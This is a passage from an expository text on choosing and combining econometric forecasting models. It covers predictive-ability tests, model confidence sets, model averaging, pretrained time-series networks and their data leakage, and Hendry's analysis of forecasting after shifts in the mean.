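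The autoregressive example shows how strong this preference can be. With 200 quarters of data, the AR(2) forecasts better. Its average loss is lower in about 78% of held-out comparisons, but significantly lower in only about 12%. A forecaster who requires a significant difference before choosing the AR(2) will therefore use the worse model nearly nine times out of ten.

Whether this makes forecasts worse on average depends on how often the simple model is the better forecaster, so Costantini and Kunst ran simulations. They selected a model with and without the extra test, on samples of 100 or 200 observations, and scored its forecast of the last observation. In their first design, the data came from an ARMA(1,1) process and the candidates were an AR(1) and an ARMA(1,1). With 100 observations, the test made forecasts worse at almost all parameter values except those where the AR(1) was correct.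 Even when the moving-average coefficient was 0.9 in absolute value, a forecaster using the test chose the AR(1) in about a fifth of the samples.

In the second design, the data came from more complicated ARMA(2,2) processes, and the candidates were an AR(2) and an ARMA(1,1), neither of which is a special case of the other. Both were false for most of the 48 parameter settings.

| Observations | Test improved forecasts | Test worsened them | Equal to three decimals |
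|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 10 | 4 |
| 200 | 25 | 12 | 11 |

The AR(2) was the test's benchmark and also the better forecaster in most of these settings, so any rule that leaned towards it would have done well. Many of the test's gains are under 1%, and some of these are probably luck, since each setting had 1,000 samples with one scored forecast in each. The losses could be larger. In one setting where the ARMA(1,1) was true, the test raised the squared error by 5.5% with 200 observations.

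The other two designs use artificial data that imitate real economic series. In the design resembling US output growth, where the true process switches between four regimes, the test made almost no difference. In the design resembling UK inflation, the larger model had the lower average squared error, and the test raised the squared error by 5% with 100 observations and 1% with 200.

Costantini and Kunst (2021), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, repeated the exercise with more tests, including Giacomini and White's. Some of the tests improved accuracy in small samples, but the evidence against selecting models this way was stronger, and choosing the model with the lower average loss did best in many cases. A forecaster who has reason to prefer small models can build that preference in directly by using a criterion with a heavier penalty,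 without a significance test.

### Keeping every model that might be best

Comparing models against a benchmark favours the benchmark when the data are inconclusive. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, avoid this by reporting a set of models instead of a winner. (This is Peter Hansen, not Bruce Hansen, whose simulations appear in earlier sections.) The set contains the best model with a chosen probability, as a confidence interval contains a parameter. The best model is the candidate with the lowest expected loss, and none of the candidates has to be true.

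The procedure starts with all the candidates and tests whether they have the same expected loss. If the test rejects, the researcher removes the candidate that has done worst relative to the others and tests again. When the test no longer rejects, the remaining candidates form the set.

The repeated tests in this procedure don't increase the chance of a mistake, as a long series of tests normally would, at least in large samples. As long as a clearly inferior model remains, the procedure will remove an inferior one. It can remove a best model only once all the remaining models are equally good. A test at the 10% level then has a 10% chance of rejecting, and if it doesn't reject, the procedure ends. The set therefore contains all the best models with a probability of at least 90%.

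The null of equal accuracy is no more believable here than in the Diebold–Mariano test, but failing to reject it does less harm because it only keeps more models in the set. In one simulation by Hansen and colleagues, six regressors had correlations of 0.9, and only the first affected the outcome. Under an AIC-type criterion, a regression on the second regressor alone stayed in the 90% set in 94% of samples of 50 observations, 59% of samples of 100, and none of the samples of 500. Selecting a single model in the smaller samples would have hidden how weak the evidence was about which regressor mattered.

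Hansen and colleagues applied the method to a dispute about US inflation. A Phillips curve predicts changes in inflation from unemployment or another measure of economic activity. James Stock and Mark Watson concluded in 1999 that it forecast inflation better than simple alternatives. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian concluded in 2001 that no version of it beat a naive forecast of no change. Hansen and colleagues compared 19 forecasts, including both sides' no-change forecasts. The table shows root mean squared errors for consumer price inflation, in percentage points, and whether each forecast was in the 75% set.

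| Forecast | 1970–1983 | In the set? | 1984–1996 | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last month's inflation | 3.29 | No | 2.14 | No |
| Same as last year's inflation | 2.80 | No | 1.21 | Yes |
| Phillips curve with the unemployment rate | 2.64 | No | 1.39 | Yes |
| Phillips curve with building permits | 2.11 | Yes | 1.58 | Yes |

Much of the disagreement came from the choice of benchmark. Stock and Watson's no-change forecast used the previous month's inflation, which is erratic, while Atkeson and Ohanian used the previous year's. The monthly version was easy to beat both before and after 1984. The yearly version was poor in the earlier period but had the lowest error of all 19 forecasts in the later one.

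The forecasts were also easier to tell apart in the earlier period. Inflation moved a lot from 1970 to 1983, and only 7 of the 19 forecasts stayed in the set. The Phillips curve with the unemployment rate wasn't one of them, although a version with the *change* in unemployment was. From 1984 to 1996 inflation was calm, and 18 of the 19 stayed in. Atkeson and Ohanian's forecast did best in those years. The mean squared error of the Phillips curve with the unemployment rate was 32% higher, but there wasn't enough evidence to rule out that it was as good.

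Hansen and colleagues also tried the method on 25 regressions for the US central bank's interest rate from 1979 to 2006, 24 of which were versions of the Taylor rule, which relates the rate to inflation and economic activity. Every regression the method kept included the previous quarter's interest rate. One of them was an AR(1) without inflation or economic activity, and there wasn't enough evidence in the data to distinguish it from the Taylor rules that also used the lagged rate.

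## Combining models and using large flexible ones

A forecaster who picks one model discards whatever the other candidates got right. She loses little if the chosen model is true and she has plenty of data. But when every candidate is false, each may capture something the others miss, so she has no reason to end with only one.

Selecting one model also makes an economist's conclusions look too certain. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes work by Steven Durlauf and colleagues on whether executions deter murder in the United States. Their estimates ranged from 20.9 lives saved per execution to 63.6 lives lost, depending on the assumptions about what drives homicide. An economist who selected one of these models would report a margin of error that ignored the other models' estimates.

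Suppose one model forecasts inflation of 1% and another 3%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An equal mixture of the two distributions has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.41 percentage points, which is larger than either model's because the two forecasts have different means.

### Why an average can beat both forecasts

Let two unbiased forecasts have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the first gets weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the average squared error is

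$$w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

which is smallest when

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

In the table, $\sigma_1=1$ and $\sigma_2=1.2$, so the better forecast alone has an average squared error of 1, and the worse one alone has 1.44.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Squared error, best weights | Squared error, equal weights |
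|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an equal average is more accurate than the better forecast, because the errors partly cancel. At 0.8, the best combination barely improves on the better forecast. At 0.9, the best combination gives the worse forecast a negative weight, and the equal average does 15% worse than the better forecast alone.

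The equal average does have one guarantee, which follows from the identity

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2}-\left(\frac{e_1-e_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

The simple average of two forecasts has a squared error no higher than the average of their two squared errors, and the gap grows as the forecasts disagree more. Averaging therefore does at least as well, on average, as picking one of the two at random. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this reasoning to forecasts of whole distributions. If all the forecasts are equally accurate on average, the best weights maximize the expected disagreement.

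Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. In the training example, every model that treats attendance as random would put the effect near 7 pounds, and so would their average.

### Averaging instead of selecting regressors

Averaging can also help when one model is a special case of the other. One method for this is Mallows model averaging, which Bruce Hansen proposed in 2007 and Le and Clarke (2022) describe in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*. The forecaster chooses the weights that minimize the averaged model's sum of squared residuals plus $2\hat\sigma^2$ times the weighted average number of parameters, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated error variance.

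Take two regressions that differ by one regressor, whose estimated t-value is $t$. If the larger regression gets weight $w$, the criterion equals a constant plus $\hat\sigma^2$ times

$$(1-w)^2t^2+2w.$$

The best Mallows weight is therefore $w=1-1/t^2$ when $t^2$ is above 1, and zero otherwise. AIC excludes the regressor until $t^2$ reaches 2 and then includes it in full. At $t^2=2$, the Mallows weight is one half.

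The next table compares the squared error that each method adds to the forecast, in units of $\sigma^2/n$. As before, $\tau$ is the population t-value.

| Method | $\tau=0$ | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=2$ | $\tau=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select by AIC | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 1.27 |
| Mallows average | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.41 |

The average does better than selection by AIC until the coefficient is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Beyond that, AIC nearly always includes the regressor, while the average still shrinks its coefficient a little. An economist who expects many small effects should therefore prefer the average.

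Le and Clarke prove that, under suitable conditions, six kinds of model average predict at least as well in large samples as any model they contain. For methods that choose weights to predict well, this is because they can always give all the weight to one model, so the best weights can't do worse than the best single model. In a small sample, though, errors in estimating the weights can worsen predictions more than averaging improves them.

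### Weights for truth and weights for prediction

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictive distribution by the model's posterior probability:

$$p(y_{\text{new}}\mid y)=\sum_j p(y_{\text{new}}\mid y,M_j)\,P(M_j\mid y).$$

If one of the candidates is true, the rules of probability require averaging the models' predictions, weighted by each model's posterior probability. If all are false, the posterior usually still tends towards a single model as the data accumulate, so averaging ends up selecting that model.

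Stacking chooses the weights that give the combined predictions the best score, with each model predicting observations left out of its estimation sample. John Geweke and Gianni Amisano proposed a version for time series, the optimal prediction pool, whose weights maximize the log score of the combination's past one-step-ahead forecasts. The log score is the sum of the log probabilities or densities that the forecasts gave to the outcomes.

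The recession example, with a true rate of 20% and candidates at 10% and 30%, shows how far apart the two approaches can be. If 40 of 200 quarters were recessions, the 30% model's posterior probability is 0.98, as before, so Bayesian averaging forecasts a recession with probability 0.295. A pool that gives the 30% model weight $w$ forecasts a probability of $p=0.1+0.2w$, and its average log score is

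$$0.2\log p+0.8\log(1-p).$$

This is highest at $p=0.2$, which means $w=0.5$. The pool combines two false models into a correct forecast. With more data, the Bayesian forecast would move closer to 0.30, while the pool's would stay near 0.20.

Le and Clarke's result holds for the Bayesian average here too, but only because the average ends up as good as the closer of the two models. The pool cannot give a rate outside the range of the candidates, because its weights must lie between 0 and 1. If the true rate were 35%, the pool would put all its weight on the 30% model.

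Bayesian weights also depend on the priors for each model's parameters, and *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* warns that this dependence doesn't disappear in large samples. It remains because the formula for the marginal likelihood contains the prior density at the estimate. Doubling the width of an already wide prior for one parameter therefore roughly halves the model's odds, whether there are 100 observations or 100,000.

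### Prior probabilities for false models

If a forecaster is sure that every candidate model is false, each has zero probability of being true before she sees any data. Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability from zero, so Bayesian averaging, taken literally, can't give any of the models weight.

One pragmatic reply comes from the economist Jonathan Wright, quoted in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*. He says that a forecaster needn't be a subjective Bayesian to find model averaging useful. She can treat it as a way to forecast when she is unsure of the model, and judge it by its results. Clarke and Yao instead interpret the prior as a weight on an action, so a prior of 0.3 reflects how good it would be to predict with that model, not whether the model is true.

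Both replies give reasons to accept the prior, but neither justifies updating it with Bayes' theorem. The update multiplies each model's weight by the probability of the data under that model. This is the right way to find out which model generated the data, but none of the candidates did. In the recession example, the best prediction is halfway between the models, yet updating moves almost all the weight to one of them. And if the forecasting record justifies the method, a forecaster with a long enough record could use that record to choose the weights directly.

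### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A forecaster who weights models by their past performance often does no better than one who takes a simple average of the models' forecasts. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

Estimation error is much of the explanation. In the recession example, the share of recessions in 200 independent quarters has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the pool's weight has a standard error of 0.14.

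For two forecasts, using equal weights instead of the best ones adds

$$\left(w^*-\tfrac12\right)^2\operatorname{Var}(e_1-e_2)$$

to the average squared error. Estimating the weight from $n$ past forecasts adds about $V^*/n$, where $V^*$ is the squared error with the best weights. This is the usual cost of estimating one coefficient.

If the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, equal weights raise the mean squared error by 0.039 compared with the best weights, and estimated weights do better than equal ones after 22 quarters. But competing forecasts are often more alike than this. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.05 and the correlation is 0.8, the best weight on the more accurate forecast is 0.62, equal weights raise the mean squared error by 0.006, and estimated weights don't do better until there are about 150 quarters of past forecasts.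 With 100 quarters, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.15, so it will often be further from 0.62 than 0.5 is. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier theoretical and numerical work that found the same thing.

Estimating the weights adds more error as the number of forecasts grows. Ten forecasts need nine free weights, and estimating them from 60 quarters of data raises the squared error by about 18%.

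The best weights may improve on equal weights only slightly or not at all. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, notes that equal weights are optimal if all the forecast errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. It also cites bounds derived by Graham Elliott, which show that the gain from the best weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. Weights that were best in the past may also stop being best when the economy changes.

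Even a worthwhile gain is hard to detect. In the example where estimated weights start to beat equal ones after 22 quarters, the best weights reduce the squared error by 4% compared with equal ones. A Diebold–Mariano test would need about 350 quarters (88 years) to have an even chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that when the forecaster also has to estimate the models, sampling variation in their parameters can obscure even large differences that come from the weights. Some of the evidence for the puzzle may therefore reflect weak tests, although forecasters lose little by forgoing a gain that is so hard to detect.

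Equal weights are still not safe for every list of candidates. Liu and Kuo (2016), in *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions*, say they are appropriate when the candidates predict about equally well. Averaging a good model with a poor one may predict worse than using the good one alone, as in the table's last row. Liu and Kuo estimate weights by extending the focused information criterion from single models to averages. In forecasts of quarterly US stock returns, their method had a lower cumulative squared error than the historical average return and several other averaging methods, including Mallows averaging.

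### Pretrained forecasting models

Averaging still starts from a list of models that the forecaster estimates on her own data. With a pretrained time-series model, the developers estimate the parameters of a large neural network once, on a huge collection of other series. A forecaster then enters the history of the series she wants to forecast and gets a forecast without estimating anything. Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing BISTRO* that an econometrician re-estimates her parameters for each problem, whereas the network's parameters stay fixed and only the input data change.

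Some developers train the network on simulated series, which makes its forecasts similar to those from Bayesian averaging. Suppose that half the simulated series come from an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0 and half from one with a coefficient of 0.8. Given part of a series, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is the average of the two models' forecasts, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities. A flexible enough network trained to minimize that error will approximate this average without calculating the probabilities. The mix of simulated series acts as the prior. The developers don't have to believe that any of the processes is true, but the forecasts depend on which ones they include.

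In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib and Tan (2025) estimate a single dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, which derives the behaviour of the whole economy from the decisions of households and firms. They then train their network on millions of data sets simulated from that model. Anything the theory leaves out will also be missing from the simulated data, however many data sets they generate.

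Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, use a much broader mixture. They first train a network of about a million parameters on some ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and spikes. Then, for each month of their test, they adjust it using 2,100 artificial versions of the US economy:

| Source of the artificial data | Number |
|---|---|
| Stretches of the actual data, joined in random order | 900 |
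| Bayesian vector autoregressions | 500 |
| Separate autoregressions for each series | 400 |
| Dynamic factor models | 300 |

A Bayesian vector autoregression (VAR) pulls the coefficients of an ordinary VAR towards preset values so that it can handle many variables. A dynamic factor model explains the movements of many series with a few common factors. The initial training takes about a day on one graphics processor, and each monthly adjustment takes about nine minutes.

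### Two kinds of data leakage

Carriero and colleagues designed this procedure to avoid two faults that can make a pretrained model look better than it is. They call the first temporal contamination. If developers trained a network on data up to 2024, a test of its forecasts for 2008 isn't really out of sample, because the training data may include the outcome. An economist testing an autoregression can avoid this by estimating it only on data from before 2008, but retraining a large network at every date would usually be too expensive.

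The second fault is revision bias, which also affects ordinary held-out comparisons that use revised figures. The average absolute revision to US GDP growth is more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A network trained on the final figures has used information that no forecaster had at the time, even if the training data stop before the period it forecasts.

MACROCAST's initial training uses only artificial data, so it can't contain any real outcomes. For each monthly adjustment, Carriero and colleagues generate artificial data from models estimated on the figures published by that month. They acknowledge that a little hindsight remains. Other researchers had chosen how to transform each series by looking at the full revised data, and had designed the artificial series used in the initial training. People who knew about the financial crisis also decided that those artificial series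 should include sudden jumps.

### How well the pretrained models forecast

Carriero and colleagues forecast 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, up to 12 months ahead, leaving out forecasts of the first half of 2020. They scored the forecasts against figures published about six months after each target month. MACROCAST had a lower root mean squared error than an AR(1) for about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon.

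The gains were usually small. The table gives each method's error divided by the AR(1)'s error, for the median series. Chronos-2 is a pretrained model from Amazon with 120 million parameters.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
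| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

Forecasts of some series improved much more. For total employment one month ahead, MACROCAST's error was 25% lower than the AR(1)'s. For the central bank's interest rate, MACROCAST's error was 14% lower than the AR(1)'s, and the Bayesian vector autoregression's was 56% higher. The Bayesian vector autoregression may be unusually weak here, because Carriero and colleagues applied it to changes in the interest rate, and they note that earlier studies had found better results.

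MACROCAST beat each benchmark at most horizons, but the benchmarks didn't include a simple average of forecasts. The natural benchmark to add is an equal-weighted average of forecasts from vector autoregressions, factor models and autoregressions, since MACROCAST's training data come partly from those models. Comparing MACROCAST with that average would show how much of the gain comes from the network and how much from not relying on one model.

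Chronos-2 also had a lower median error than the Bayesian vector autoregression at every horizon in the table. Carriero and colleagues report that Pablo Guerron-Quintana and two co-authors compared the two methods on small, medium and large sets of US variables and also found Chronos-2 more accurate on average, especially in crises. Adjusting it to a short sample of macroeconomic data made most of its forecasts worse, which they attributed to overfitting.

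Part of Chronos-2's success may come from leakage, since its developers trained it on real series as well as artificial ones. It improved most on the AR(1) for housing, where its median error 12 months ahead was 24% lower than the AR(1)'s, while MACROCAST's was 8% lower. Carriero and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2's wider training data may explain some of this difference. Across the full set of series, MACROCAST matched Chronos-2 without that possible advantage.

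Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested their model, *Chronos-2*, on 110 components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. When it forecast each component separately, it did about as well as automatically chosen ARIMA and exponential-smoothing models. When it forecast related components together, it had lower errors than either in most cases, both 3 and 12 months ahead. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but they probably overstate the evidence because the comparisons aren't independent, since the prices of the 110 components rose and fell together in one inflationary episode.

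The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, has its own model, BISTRO. Koyuncu and colleagues started from a general model called MOIRAI, for which economic and financial data made up only about 0.1% of the training data, and trained it further on 4,925 series from 63 economies. They compared it with MOIRAI and an AR(1), but not with a Bayesian vector autoregression. Their summary table gives these ratios to the AR(1)'s error:

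| Series | Shortest horizon | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| GDP growth | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |

By these figures, BISTRO is useful for unemployment and GDP except at the longest horizon, and makes little difference for inflation. The paper's text is more favourable in places. For inflation 12 months ahead, it gives a ratio of 0.851, while the table gives 1.03.

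The test periods were 1995, 2005, 2015 and the years from 2023. Koyuncu and colleagues say that they trained BISTRO on all the data from 1984 to 2024 except those periods, but elsewhere they describe a training sample that expands over time. If the first description is right, the training data for the 1995 forecasts included 1996. Annual inflation in 1996 depends partly on prices in 1995, so BISTRO's training data contained information about the test period that was not available to the AR(1). Koyuncu and colleagues also set data revisions aside because, they say, these are small for most series other than GDP.

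BISTRO's most striking result is its forecast of US inflation in 2021. Using data up to June of that year, the AR(1) and MOIRAI predicted that inflation would soon fall, while BISTRO correctly predicted that it would persist. However, BISTRO's training data included 2021. Koyuncu and colleagues reply that the series had no labels, and that a network that had memorised them would have reproduced the surge exactly. That makes exact recall unlikely, but inflation rose in many countries in 2021 and 2022, and a network trained on those series could have learned that such a rise tends to last. This would be a weaker form of leakage, because a forecaster in June 2021 could not yet have learned that from the same episode.

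Forecasters can compare or combine pretrained and conventional models. For a short history and a modest number of variables, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) recommends starting with an autoregression, a Bayesian vector autoregression and a pretrained model, and comparing them on the same task. In a 2025 study, Carriero and colleagues found that a hybrid of econometric and pretrained models consistently forecast US series better than either kind alone.

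## Forecasting when the economy changes

Every method of choosing a model described so far uses the past as a guide to the future. This can fail after a location shift, a sudden change in the mean or trend around which a series moves. A model that described the past correctly may then forecast worse than a very crude one. David Hendry and his colleagues have developed a theory of forecasting centered on this problem, as well as a method of choosing models that looks for past shifts.

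### A jump in the mean

Suppose a series varies independently around a constant mean with variance $s^2$, until the mean jumps by $d$. One forecaster always predicts the old mean, which was the best forecast before the jump. Another forecaster predicts that next quarter's value will equal this quarter's.

Before the jump, the first forecaster, who predicts the mean, has an average squared error of $s^2$. The second, who predicts no change, has $2s^2$, because her error includes the random part of this quarter's value as well as next quarter's. Neither foresees the jump, which adds $d^2$ to both. From the following quarter on, the no-change forecast reflects the new mean, and its average squared error returns to $2s^2$. The first forecaster's is $s^2+d^2$ for as long as the forecast is still the old mean, so the no-change forecast is better whenever $d$ is larger than $s$.

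The table gives the average squared errors, in units of $s^2$, when $d=2s$. It also includes a compromise, the average of the last four values.

| Quarter | Old mean | No change | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Quarter of the jump | 5 | 6 | 5.25 |
| One quarter later | 5 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Two quarters later | 5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Three quarters later | 5 | 2 | 1.50 |
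| Four quarters later | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The no-change forecast is better only if jumps are frequent or the first forecaster is slow to notice them. Suppose she uses the old mean in the quarter of the jump and the next three quarters, then learns the new mean exactly. With jumps of this size, the no-change forecast does better overall only if jumps come more than once every three years.

### Why shifts in the mean do most of the damage

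Hendry (2011), in *Mathematical Models and Economic Forecasting*, shows with simulated data that a large change in a coefficient can do almost no harm to forecasts. His process is

$$y_t=a+b\,y_{t-1}+z_t+e_t,$$

where $z_t$ and $e_t$ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. He estimated an autoregression that wrongly left out $z$ on 40 observations with $b=0.8$, and then cut $b$ to 0.4. When $a$ was zero, the forecasts were hardly worse, and a test for constant coefficients rejected barely more often than if nothing had changed.

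When $a$ was 10, the same cut in $b$ made the forecasts badly wrong, and the test rejected every time. The long-run mean of $y$ is $a/(1-b)$. In the first case $a$ was zero, so the mean stayed at zero after the change. In the second case the mean fell from 50 to about 16.7, but the model's forecasts kept reverting towards 50.

The next table shows the average path of the series after the change, starting from 50. It compares one-step forecasts from the old equation, $10+0.8y_{t-1}$, with forecasts from a differenced version that Hendry recommends after a shift.

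| Period after the change | Average outcome | Old equation | Differenced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Long run | 16.7 | 23.3 | 16.7 |

In each of periods 2 to 5, the old equation predicts a recovery from the previous value, but the series falls instead. The equation's error shrinks but never disappears.

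Hendry lists the possible sources of a forecast error and works out which of them make forecasts wrong on average. Omitting $z$ makes the errors more variable but does not push them in one direction, since $z$ is as likely to be above its mean as below it. Estimation error is small in a reasonably long sample. A change in $b$ alone does little if the long-run mean stays the same. Once the forecaster has dealt with earlier shifts and measured the latest data accurately, the average error in the first period is about

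$$(1-b^*)(\mu^*-\mu),$$

where the stars mark the new values and $\mu$ is the long-run mean. Here it is $0.6\times(16.7-50)=-20$, which matches the table.

The result applies to any model with a fixed long-run mean, including most regressions, vector autoregressions and dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models. Castle, Clements and Hendry similarly attribute most forecast failures to structural breaks and consider misspecification relatively benign when no break occurs.

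### What forecast success and failure show

*Deciding between alternative approaches in macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2018) compares a failed economic forecast to a failed forecast of a rocket's landing. Scientists expect the rocket to land on the moon on 4 July, but a meteor knocks it off course. Their forecast is badly wrong, yet nobody concludes that Newton's theory of gravitation is false. Similarly, the old mean in the jumping-mean example was exactly right for the past, but its forecasts still failed.

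Conversely, a model that explains nothing may forecast well. Hendry fitted an autoregression to year-on-year changes in Japanese exports from 2000 to mid-2008, when they looked stable. Exports then fell by 70%. The differenced version of the autoregression does not explain Japan's exports, but its mean squared error for 2008 to 2011 was 0.29, compared with 0.56 for the original.

Good forecasts can also hide a change that matters for policy. Suppose that in Hendry's simulated process $b$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while $a$ rises from 10 to 30. The long-run mean stays at 50, and forecasts from the old equation remain fairly good. But the long-run effect on $y$ of a permanent one-unit rise in $z$ falls from 5 to 1.7. A government that controlled $z$ and trusted the equation because of its forecasting record would expect three times the effect it got.

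The same difficulty affects held-out comparisons, because their result can depend on when a shift happened. Suppose 100 held-out quarters contain one jump of $2s$, and a forecaster estimates the mean only once, before those quarters begin. The no-change forecast has the lower average squared error if the jump comes more than 26 quarters before the end, and the mean does if it comes later. She couldn't tell from either ranking which forecast to use in the next stable period.

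Forecasts still provide some evidence. A failed forecast shows a change in something the model left out or treated as fixed, and it counts against any theory that was supposed to hold through such a change. When a rocket goes off course, scientists can check whether a meteor hit it. An economist who blames every failure on an unforeseen shift, without independent evidence of one, is protecting her theory much as economists did when they told Haavelmo that their data were of the wrong kind.

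### Forecasting devices that adapt quickly

Hendry's differenced forecast is

$$\tilde y_{t+1}=y_t+b\,(y_t-y_{t-1}),$$

with $b$ still at its old estimate. It contains no long-run mean, so it can't be pulled back to an obsolete one. The latest change in $y$ also reflects the new coefficients and any variables that the model omits, so the forecaster benefits from them without having to identify them. But in a stable economy, the error of this forecast is next quarter's shock minus this quarter's, which has twice the variance of a single shock. As the table of Hendry's example shows, it can also overshoot just after a shift.

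A forecaster can take a middle course by estimating the mean from the last few observations, as in the four-quarter average. A shorter window adapts faster but gives a noisier estimate. For shifts in trend, Castle, Doornik and Hendry's *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend* suggests watching for a run of forecast errors that have the same sign and keep growing. The forecaster first corrects each forecast for the recent errors, and later replaces these corrections with a new trend.

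An ordinary autoregression sometimes adapts to a change even though it wasn't designed to. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted an AR(1) to monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020, a period that included the record fall during the Covid lockdowns. The model fitted very badly until they added seven variables marking sudden changes, after which it fitted very well. But the plain AR(1) forecast GDP well for each month from January 2021 to June 2022, while the larger model's forecasts were bad.

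Their explanation is that an unmodelled shift in the mean pushes the estimated coefficient on last month's value towards one, so the AR(1) predicts almost no change from last month. The larger model treated the lockdowns only as changes in the intercept, but the coefficient on past GDP may have changed too. They propose letting that coefficient change at each detected shift, and find that this can markedly improve forecasts. They acknowledge that, with only 24 months of data, overfitting or an unlucky starting date could also explain the results.

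### From a general model to a specific one

Hendry still wants economists to look for models that describe the past well, since forecasting is only one of their uses. In his general-to-specific method, an economist starts with a broad model containing the variables that theory suggests, other plausible variables, their lags and some nonlinear terms. She checks that the model fits without obvious faults, then removes insignificant variables, repeating the checks as she goes. Programs such as PcGets and its successor Autometrics try removing variables in many different orders, so the result depends less on which variable they test first. The program that Hoover and Perez tested worked in a similar way.

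A model is *congruent* if it matches the evidence in the data, so that tests detect no failure of its assumptions. *A Tale of 3 Cities* (Castle and Hendry, 2011) describes five standard tests, for correlated errors, changing error variance, non-normal errors, nonlinearity and changing coefficients. Each test has a 1% chance of rejecting a model without faults, so the chance that at least one of them rejects it is about 5%.

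One model *encompasses* another if it can account for the other's results. For example, let $y=x+e$, and let $w$ be a variable that has a correlation of 0.9 with $x$ but no effect of its own. All the variables have mean zero, and $x$ and $w$ have variance 1. An economist who regresses $y$ on $w$ will find a coefficient of 0.9, as the model with $x$ predicts. If $w$ were the only variable that affected $y$, a regression of $y$ on $x$ would give $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, but it actually gives 1. The model with $x$ therefore encompasses the model with $w$, but not the reverse. If several small models remain after the search, the economist can use encompassing to choose between them.

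The data-generating process (DGP) for the whole economy is far too large to model, so researchers search for the local DGP, the process that generates the chosen variables. Hendry wants a well-specified model of it partly because significance tests are unreliable without one. For instance, an unmodelled shift can make the errors look correlated over time. Castle and Hendry warn that robust standard errors won't fix this, because they adjust for the correlation but leave the shift out of the model.

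A false model can be congruent, meaning that it passes these tests, if its faults are too small for them to detect in the sample. In the moving-average example with coefficient 0.5 and 200 observations, the AR(3) is false, but a 5% test would detect the missing fourth lag only about 10% of the time.

### Searching for shifts

The program adds indicators to the starting model to find shifts at unknown dates. An impulse indicator equals 1 in one period and 0 in all others, so it removes the influence of that observation. A step indicator equals 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards, so it lets the mean jump.

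With an indicator for every period, the model has at least as many variables as observations, so the economist can't estimate them all at once. In the simplest version of the method, she includes the impulse indicators for the first half of the sample and records the significant ones, then does the same for the second half. Finally, she puts the recorded indicators in one model and tests them again. With 100 observations, no real outliers and a 1% significance level, she keeps about one indicator by mistake, which has the same effect as dropping one observation.

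Hendry applies step indicators to the long-run history of UK wage growth and unemployment. At a 0.1% significance level, he counts ten major shifts in wage growth and eleven in unemployment, and links them to wars, oil crises and policy changes. Many of these events affected both series, but often at different times, so a simple Phillips curve relating wage growth to unemployment keeps shifting. In a larger model of real wages he describes, almost all the shifts cancel out, because shifts in one variable account for shifts in another.

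An economist who trusts her theory can keep its variables throughout the search. She removes the part of every other candidate variable that the theory's variables predict, then searches over what remains. The estimated coefficients on the theory's variables are the same as if she had never searched. If the theory is complete and she tests 100 extra variables at the 0.2% level, the chance of keeping three or more is about 0.1%, so keeping three would be strong evidence that the theory is incomplete. The coefficients on the theory's variables would still be as biased as if she had estimated the theory alone, but she would know that there was a problem.

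### How strict should the tests be?

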